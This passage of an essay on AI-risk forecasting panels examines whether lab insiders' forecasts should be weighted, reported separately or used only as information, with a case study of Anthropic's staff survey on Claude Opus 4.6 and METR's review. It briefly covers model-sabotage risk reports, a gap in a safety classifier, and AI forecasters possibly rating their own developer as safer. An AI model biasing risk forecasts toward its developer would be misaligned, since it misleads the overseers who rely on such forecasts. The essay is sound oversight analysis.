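Industry staff were hard to recruit. Of the 1,640 people on the institute's industry list, 57 (3.5%) completed a survey, compared with 11% of those on its policy list. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded to the first survey. Murphy and colleagues define the top labs as the ten behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power.

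The institute corrected for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking gives each respondent a weight, then adjusts the weights until the sample matches a target population on several characteristics. Suppose 100 people respond, 8 of them from top labs and 28 with ties to effective altruism, and the targets are 18% and 14%, as in LEAP. The pollster first multiplies each lab employee's weight by 18/8, or 2.25, and everyone else's by 82/92, or 0.89. The pollster then cuts the weight of people with ties to effective altruism by about half. If half of the lab employees have such ties, this lowers the labs' share from 18% to about 15%, so the pollster repeats both steps until the shares stop changing.

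LEAP also rakes on age, gender, education, continent and years of experience, and gives the four fields equal weight. The result was close to the targets but did not match all of them exactly. Top-lab staff ended up with 16% of the weight.

Raking corrects for who answers but not for bias in their answers, so if lab staff are biased, doubling their weight doubles the effect of the bias. Suppose that top-lab staff average 3% and everyone else averages 11.4%. The mean is 10.7% if lab staff have 8% of the weight, 10.1% if they have 16%, and 9.9% if they have the full 18%, so a routine correction for low response would bring the mean below a 10% trigger.

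The method also assumes that the lab employees who ignored the invitation would have answered like those who accepted it. That could easily be wrong if, for example, the most worried employees are also the most afraid of breaking a confidentiality agreement. The target weights are also partly a matter of choice. Industry staff received 36% of the invitations, but the institute gave them 25% of the weight so that the four fields would count equally. Either share is defensible for a survey of expert opinion, but that doesn't make either one the right weight for insiders in a forecast of risk.

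Murphy and colleagues found that the weights made little difference to LEAP's results. This is to be expected if the groups mostly agree, because reweighting people who give similar answers hardly changes the overall result.

### Agreement, or too few people to tell

The groups mostly agreed. Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. They compared four types of expert in pairs, which gave six comparisons per forecast and 408 in total. In each comparison, they tested whether one group's answers tended to be higher than the other's. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 32 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance would have produced about 20 if the groups had held identical views.

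Murphy and colleagues call the result similar to chance and say it raises questions about the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress than others. The 408 tests are far from independent, because the 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, each asked for several dates or levels of confidence, and the same people answered them all. If the tests were independent, 32 would be high, about 2.6 standard deviations above the 20 expected by chance. As it is, a few of the 32 differences could be real, or none.

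This is useful evidence against a large gap between industry and everyone else in forecasts of the pace of progress, but much weaker evidence about insiders' forecasts of risk. Only half of the comparisons involve industry, most of the industry group worked outside the five leading companies, and the questions covered topics such as mathematics benchmarks, drug discovery and electricity use rather than catastrophe.

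Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power, and the small number of lab staff makes this a problem here too. By a rough calculation, if the 20 employees of the five leading companies were compared with the other 319 experts, the average gap would have to be about 0.65 standard deviations for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If individual forecasts of a catastrophe have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, that is a gap of 1.3, or a factor of 3.6 in the odds. The test would miss a bias of 1, as in the earlier worked example, about two times in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 35 lab employees, and detecting a bias of 0.6 would take about 120.

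Later surveys have not filled this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of its 2026 risk wave gives separate results for experts, superforecasters and the public, but counts industry staff among the experts. A related survey of AI's economic effects, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, drew on lists of about 2,200 company staff, including some duplicates, and got 27 usable responses from industry. For most results, the organizers combined those 27 people with 25 policy researchers as "AI experts". The combined group's median estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 was 15%, compared with 10% among economists, but that figure doesn't separate the company staff's forecasts from the policy researchers'.

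The differences within groups are also much larger than those between them. When LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. Reporting only the medians can make each group look more united than it is, so a panel should publish each group's quartiles as well.

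### Leaders and staff

Lab leaders have made much bolder predictions than the median LEAP expert. Murphy and colleagues note that some leaders expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel mostly rejected such dates. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Elon Musk agreed with a social media post saying that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, while the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%.

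Insiders and outsiders disagree sharply if "insiders" means the people quoted in the news, but there is little sign of disagreement if it means industry employees who fill in a survey. These two kinds of insider differ in audience and incentives as well as seniority. A chief executive speaks in public and may also be addressing investors or legislators, while a LEAP panelist answers a fixed question, is rewarded for accuracy, and has no audience to impress. Leaders also own far more of their companies than most engineers do.

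Some of the gap comes from comparing answers to different questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in an interview that two or three people with AI would be able to run a billion-dollar company, and thought this would happen in less than two and a half years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares this with the panel's median date of 2032. But the panel was forecasting when three companies with at most five employees would each be worth $10 billion, which is a much harder test, so someone could agree with both forecasts.

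On risk, at least one leader is more alarmed than the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050. Extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophe, so the gap would probably be larger if both had forecast the same event.

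Staff who speak publicly are also a selected group. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes the attention some current and former Anthropic employees drew in September 2026 by saying they believed AI might wipe out humanity. Their statements are evidence that some people inside the company hold this view, but not of how common it is, since colleagues who think the risk is small have less reason to post about it.

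A panel should therefore quote leaders' public statements exactly, report them separately from the survey, and calculate the insider figure only from people who answered the same questions as everyone else. If a leader does join the panel, using the median limits that person's influence. For example, if 19 engineers say 3% and one chief executive says 25%, the mean is 4.1% and the median is 3%. The chief executive's forecast still deserves attention, because leaders did well in Todd's comparison of forecasts about capabilities.

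### How readers use two numbers

The most obvious drawback of separate reporting is that people will quote whichever number suits them. If a table shows 11.4% for outsiders and 3% for insiders, a campaigner can say that independent forecasters put the risk of a catastrophe above the government's threshold, and a lobbyist can say that the people who know the technology best put it at 3%. Both statements would be accurate. Comparing the groups' past accuracy won't settle the argument if their records are about equal, as they were for the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

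Even a single group's number can cause a dispute. After LEAP asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark, the institute's summary presented them as bullish about AI. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report gave a very different picture. Outsiders on AI risk can still have a stake in other questions about AI. Good Judgment, for example, maintains the list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in how long they stay ahead of AI. A panel can limit selective quotation by publishing the groups' numbers in one sentence and by saying in advance which number, if any, will guide a decision.

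Publishing the average for a small group can compromise privacy by revealing individual answers. If a panel publishes a mean of 3% for three insiders, and two of them share their answers of 2% and 3% with each other, they can work out that the third said 4%. Repeated surveys make this easier. Suppose the mean for 20 lab employees is 5%, one of them leaves, and the mean for the other 19 is 4.5% in the next survey. If nobody else has changed their answer, the person who left must have said 14.5%.

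An employer could do the same calculation, and staff who expect this may give safer answers. LEAP's 20 employees of leading companies average four per company, so publishing a separate number for each company would badly expose them. A panel could withhold results for any group smaller than about ten and report medians instead of means. It should also check written explanations for details that identify the author. But with that minimum, a panel that can't recruit about ten insiders couldn't report their forecasts separately.

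Publishing a separate insider forecast discloses the insiders' conflict of interest, and experiments suggest that such disclosure can backfire. In the best-known experiment, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), volunteers guessed the value of coins in jars they saw briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. The advisers suggested about $16 on average when they were paid for the volunteers' accuracy, about $20 when they were paid more for higher guesses and the volunteers didn't know it, and about $24 when the volunteers did know.

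The volunteers' average guesses in the three cases were about $14, $17 and $18. They discounted the advice more after the warning, by about $6 instead of $3, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by more than the extra discount. Besides trying to cancel the discount they expected, the advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the other person had been warned.

In Sah's later replication, the warning had little effect, so readers of an insider number may take it nearly at face value. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found a remedy in their 2011 follow-up, which was to show people biased and unbiased advice together. Reporting insiders and outsiders separately does roughly this if the two numbers appear side by side. An insider forecast published alone with a note about share ownership would be more like the condition that backfired.

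The coin experiments also overstate the danger in one respect, because each adviser had only one reader and could expect to influence that person's guess. A lab employee whose forecast is one of 20 pooled into a published median has much less to gain by exaggerating.

### A trigger that reads two numbers

A trigger for government action needs a rule for turning the two groups' means into one decision. If the threshold is 10%, the government could act when the outsiders' mean exceeds it, when either group's mean does, or when both do. The table applies each rule to the ten-person pool and to the reversed case, in which the insiders are the worried group.

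It also gives error rates under invented assumptions. When action is warranted, the outsiders' mean passes 10% in 80% of cases and the insiders' mean does in 50%. When action isn't warranted, the outsiders' mean passes 10% in 20% of cases and the insiders' mean does in 10%. It also assumes that the two groups' errors are independent.

| Rule | Outsiders 11.4%, insiders 3% | Outsiders 6.1%, insiders 15.5% | Missed dangers | False alarms |
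| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders above 10% | Act | Don't act | 20% | 20% |
| Either group above 10% | Act | Act | 10% | 28% |
| Both groups above 10% | Don't act | Don't act | 60% | 2% |

If the government acts only on the outsiders' number, it makes the same decisions as it would if insiders were excluded, but the public can still see what insiders think. Insiders also have less motive to slant their answers, since their number doesn't affect decisions. The drawback is that when insiders are more worried than outsiders, lab staff could report a 15.5% chance of catastrophe and the government would do nothing.

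Acting when either group's number is high enough fixes that. It halves the missed dangers compared with the outsiders-only rule, but raises false alarms from 20% to 28%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often action is warranted. If it is warranted one time in ten, the either-group rule is better only if a missed danger is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible if the danger is a catastrophe and the action is a temporary delay, but less so if the action is a long ban.

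Under the either-group rule, insiders also can't prevent action by giving dishonestly low forecasts, because the outsiders' forecast is enough to trigger it. But insiders who want action, perhaps because a licensing rule would hurt their smaller competitors, can trigger it on their own. With only three insiders, one person could do this. If the insider who said 2% said 24% instead, the insiders' mean would be 10.3%. If the rule used the insiders' median, at least two of the three would have to answer above 10%.

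Requiring both numbers to pass 10% gives insiders a veto. The rule misses 60% of the dangers in the table even when insiders are honest, and all of them when insiders are determined to prevent action. It makes sense mainly for measures that would do great harm if imposed by mistake, and even then only if the panel has good reason to trust its insiders.

Insiders' and outsiders' errors are likely to be related, because they read much of the same research. The two groups would then pass or fail the trigger together more often, and the three rules would differ less than the table suggests.

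Under a fourth rule, the government could demand an explanation whenever the two numbers differ by more than 1 in log-odds. The rule would apply to both the ten-person pool, where the gap is 1.4, and the reversed case, where it is just over 1. In the ten-person pool, the insiders would have to say what they know that makes 3% reasonable, and the outsiders would then forecast again. The government would act if the outsiders' mean stayed at 11.4%, but not if it fell to 8% after they saw convincing test results.

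The smaller the groups, the larger the gap between them should be before it needs an explanation. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the average forecasts of three insiders and seven outsiders with the same underlying views would differ by more than 1 by chance about one time in seven. With 20 people in each group, that would happen about one time in 600.

The rule also needs a deadline and a default. Otherwise, insiders who want to prevent action could give very low forecasts to start an inquiry, then take months to answer it. The government could allow 30 days and announce in advance that it will use the outsiders' latest forecast if the insiders have not explained theirs by then. Insiders with reassuring evidence would have a reason to produce it quickly, and those without any could delay the decision by at most a month.

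## Insiders as informants, outsiders as forecasters

Under the informant approach, insiders share what they know with the panel and answer its questions, but only people with no stake in a lab give probabilities. In the ten-person pool, the three insiders would explain the basis for their estimates of 2, 3 and 4%. The pooled forecast would combine only the probabilities the seven outsiders gave after hearing them.

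Down-weighting insiders' forecasts also discounts what only they know. If they show their evidence to the outsiders instead, all seven can revise their forecasts, and the evidence can have its full effect. Insiders also can't lower the pooled forecast just by saying 0%, because the panel ignores their numbers. In the XPT, months of argument barely moved the two sides, but the argument was largely about public evidence. An informant can bring evidence the forecasters haven't seen.

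### The cancer agency's Invited Specialists

The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has an established version of this arrangement. Its Monographs classify chemicals, infections and other agents by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. A Working Group of scientists writes each Monograph and decides the classification. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019), which led to the current rules, reaffirmed that every Working Group member must be free of conflicts of interest.

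Some of the people who know a subject best have conflicts of interest, and IARC can bring them in as Invited Specialists. According to IARC's *Preliminary List of Participants* for a 2025–26 meeting on lung cancer screening, these specialists may not chair the meeting or a subgroup, draft text that describes or interprets cancer data, or take part in the evaluations. They can still join the scientific discussion, answer members' questions and draft text on other matters.

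The list named 24 members and one Invited Specialist, Peter Mazzone of the Cleveland Clinic, whose unit receives research money from several companies that develop cancer tests. IARC allowed some people with other company ties to be full members. One had advised AstraZeneca on a project that ended two years earlier, and another worked in a unit with an AstraZeneca grant that an outside foundation managed. An AI panel could similarly use an engineer who owns shares in a lab as an informant, but accept a professor who once advised a lab as a forecaster.

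IARC gives Observers a smaller role. It says they may speak only when the chair invites them, usually after they have listened to a discussion of the data. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, complains that IARC confines experts from outside academia and research institutes to this role. The council's members have an obvious stake, but the complaint matters for AI because a panel that lets lab staff speak only when invited may never think to ask about what they know.

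IARC's experience is stronger evidence that the two roles can be separated than that separating them makes forecasts more accurate. Its working groups judge how strong the evidence is, mostly from published studies, whereas an AI panel has to give a probability, and much of the evidence it needs is secret.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Any model with that ability crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which required the company to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

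Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated research tasks that Anthropic had built to rule this ability out. It scored 0.612 on one set, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out. On another task, with experimental software around it, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold gain. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which describes its tests, that its decision therefore rested "primarily" on a survey of 16 technical staff.

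The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software tools around it. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of the five who gave the last two answers had contradicted them elsewhere, for example by saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could replace a researcher.

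In the system card, Anthropic published the initial answers, called this case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said the model was in a "gray zone". It also promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it would have if the model had crossed the threshold, so the survey mattered less than its role suggests. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was still alarmed that Anthropic had relied on its employees' opinions, though he thought other labs' systems were worse.

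Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lacked much of that caution. The company wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". It did not mention the five initial answers in its summary of the survey, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

The answers could not support such a precise conclusion, because the lowest option on the questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% would have ticked the same box. If "likely" means at least 50% and "already possible" means 100%, the initial answers fit any mean from 22% to 66%. Even if all 16 people had chosen the lowest option after the follow-up, their mean could have been anywhere from 0 to just under 50%.

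### METR's review

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the risk report's section on automated research between March and May 2026. Anthropic told METR that one of the five people had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

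METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version that assumes Anthropic will correct this, makes several other objections. METR considered these significant:

- The lowest option was too broad to show that the risk was very low.
- METR doubted that staff could accurately judge how AI affects their work, based on its own earlier trials with software developers.
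- AI could speed up research dramatically before it replaced researchers completely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.
- Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

METR also had smaller objections to how Anthropic ran the survey. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Staff might have felt pressure to give a reassuring answer when Anthropic contacted them. METR had no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

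Even without any pressure, the follow-up could reduce the number of worried answers but not increase it, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. The sample was also small. Even if 17% of all technical staff had thought the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

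METR could make many of these criticisms only because Anthropic gave it material the public had not seen, including the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the risk report and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up research. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. With this access, an outsider found a missing answer that readers of the published report could not have noticed, which is how the informant approach is meant to work.

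METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without that outside evidence.

Some of that evidence became available only after the model's release, so it would not have helped a government that had to decide beforehand. METR also gave its verdict in words rather than as a probability, and a government with a 10% trigger would need to know whether "very low" meant 0.1% or 5%.

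Anthropic could veto publication of the review. A veto can distort what the public sees even if each published review is honest. If one review in five found a serious danger and labs blocked half of those, only one in nine published reviews would report a serious danger. Anthropic let this critical review appear and removed nothing from it. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

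### What later reports changed

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that it expected these numbers to fall after a "clarifying dialogue" but had not held one this time. Skipping the dialogue removed the one-sided follow-up, although Anthropic still assumed that a dialogue would lower the numbers.

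Five out of 16 staff, a slightly larger share, had initially said yes about the weaker Opus 4.6. The difference could easily be due to chance, which suggests that surveys this small can't detect even a clear improvement in a model's abilities.

Anthropic also relied less on the survey. It concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched them work with the model. The company admitted that it was hard to show others the basis for this judgment. For outsiders, that is worse than a badly worded survey question, which they can at least criticize. But Anthropic also published examples of the model's mistakes, which outsiders can assess for themselves. One was a tutorial that still contained errors after the user had twice asked for fact-checking.

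The threshold had also changed. A model now crossed it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sped up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition covers the partial automation that METR was worried about, but it requires a measurement that outsiders can't easily check. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it is unclear what the company meant by a fourfold gain in staff productivity. Anthropic warns that doubling each person's productivity would not double the pace of progress.

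Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, was no more capable overall than the company's strongest existing model, so it did not require a fresh judgment of this kind. By August, Anthropic's staff were merging code that Claude had mostly written. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", though with noticeably less conviction. Having someone without a stake make such an estimate becomes more useful as the company's own estimate approaches the threshold it has set.

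### The same case under the other treatments

Excluding Anthropic's staff would have removed the main evidence about Opus 4.6. The automated tasks would have remained, but the model had already passed most of them, so they could no longer distinguish a model that was good at short, well-defined tasks from one that could replace a researcher. Outsiders might still have guessed correctly, but before the release they would have had little to base their guess on.

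Giving the staff less weight could not have fixed the question. Suppose outsiders put the chance at 10%, and the staff's mean could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. With 30% of the weight on the staff, the pooled forecast is between 7% and 22%. Halving their weight narrows the range to between 8.5% and 16%, but only by discarding more of the information in their answers.

Track-record weighting would have had the same difficulty. The question covered only three months, so a panel could have scored the answers by May. But the survey recorded a forecast of 1% and a forecast of 49% both as "unlikely", and if the model had not become able to replace a researcher, their Brier scores would have been 0.0001 and 0.24. Separate reporting would have put the staff's "under 50%" next to METR's "very low", and readers could not have told whether the two disagreed.

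METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people give any percentage. Either change would have made every way of handling insiders' forecasts more useful. Treating insiders as informants depends least on such a change, because the staff's observations were more informative than their votes. The staff reported that the model couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans. An outside panel could have asked for examples, compared them with a new researcher's work and given its own probability.

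### Choosing what to show

The main weakness of the informant approach is that informants can mislead a panel by choosing what to show it, even if they say nothing false. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would set off an alarm on half of a lab's tests, and a safe one on a tenth of them. The lab shows the panel three tests with no alarm.

If those were the only tests the lab ran, the panel should lower its estimate to about 1.9%. But if the lab ran ten and picked three that set off no alarm, the panel should lower it only to 9.5%, because even a dangerous model would almost always pass at least three of the ten. If five of the ten tests set off an alarm, a panel that saw all the results should raise its estimate to about 95%.

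IARC lets companies submit unpublished studies through a regulator, but its Working Group considers a study only if enough information about it is public for others to check its quality, its results, and whether someone selected it from a larger set of studies. An AI panel could similarly require a list of every test a lab ran on a model, including abandoned ones, before looking at any results. It could not always insist on publication, since some tests describe how to carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. In those cases, a few outsiders would have to see the full results and report whether the published selection was fair.

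METR already did something similar in early 2026, when it assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies had not removed any information that was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR therefore don't have to trust the companies to choose what to leave out.

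Insiders sometimes leave out a fact because they don't know it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. No informant could have told a panel about the gap during those months. Outsiders therefore need to be able to run their own tests as well as ask questions.

A lab with reassuring results usually has a reason to share them, so if it refuses, that is some evidence that the results are bad. The evidence is weaker if the lab protects trade secrets by refusing every request of that type. A panel can make a refusal more informative by agreeing with the lab, before anyone knows the results, on which ones the lab will share.

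### Choosing the outsiders

Outsiders who depend on a lab for access may hesitate to criticize it, even if they have no job or shares there. A panel can reduce that pressure if a government, not the lab, grants the access. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. If such a body chose the reviewers, they would at least not owe their access to the managers they were judging.

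AI forecasting systems could also serve as outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, although the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024. These systems have no salary or shares, but the strongest include entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, and others rely partly on commercially available models. A lab could therefore influence forecasts of its own risk through how it trains its models, even unintentionally. A panel could check whether systems built on different labs' models each rate their own developer as safer, but this would not reveal a bias that all the labs share. Systems built on the same model are also likely to share errors, so they should not each count as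 a separate forecaster. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) adds that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For now, a panel on AI risk would do better to publish these systems' forecasts beside the human ones than to replace its outsiders with them.

Human outsiders can also acquire a stake after they join. Someone who learns from an informant that a lab's next model has failed a safety test could profit by selling the lab's shares before the news becomes public. IARC bars Working Group members from using inside information from a meeting, or doing paid consulting on its topic, until the final Monograph comes out. It also posts the names of potential members about two months before a meeting, so that anyone who knows of an undisclosed conflict can report it. A panel on AI risk could adopt both rules and ban members from trading lab shares or negotiating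 for lab jobs until it publishes its forecast.
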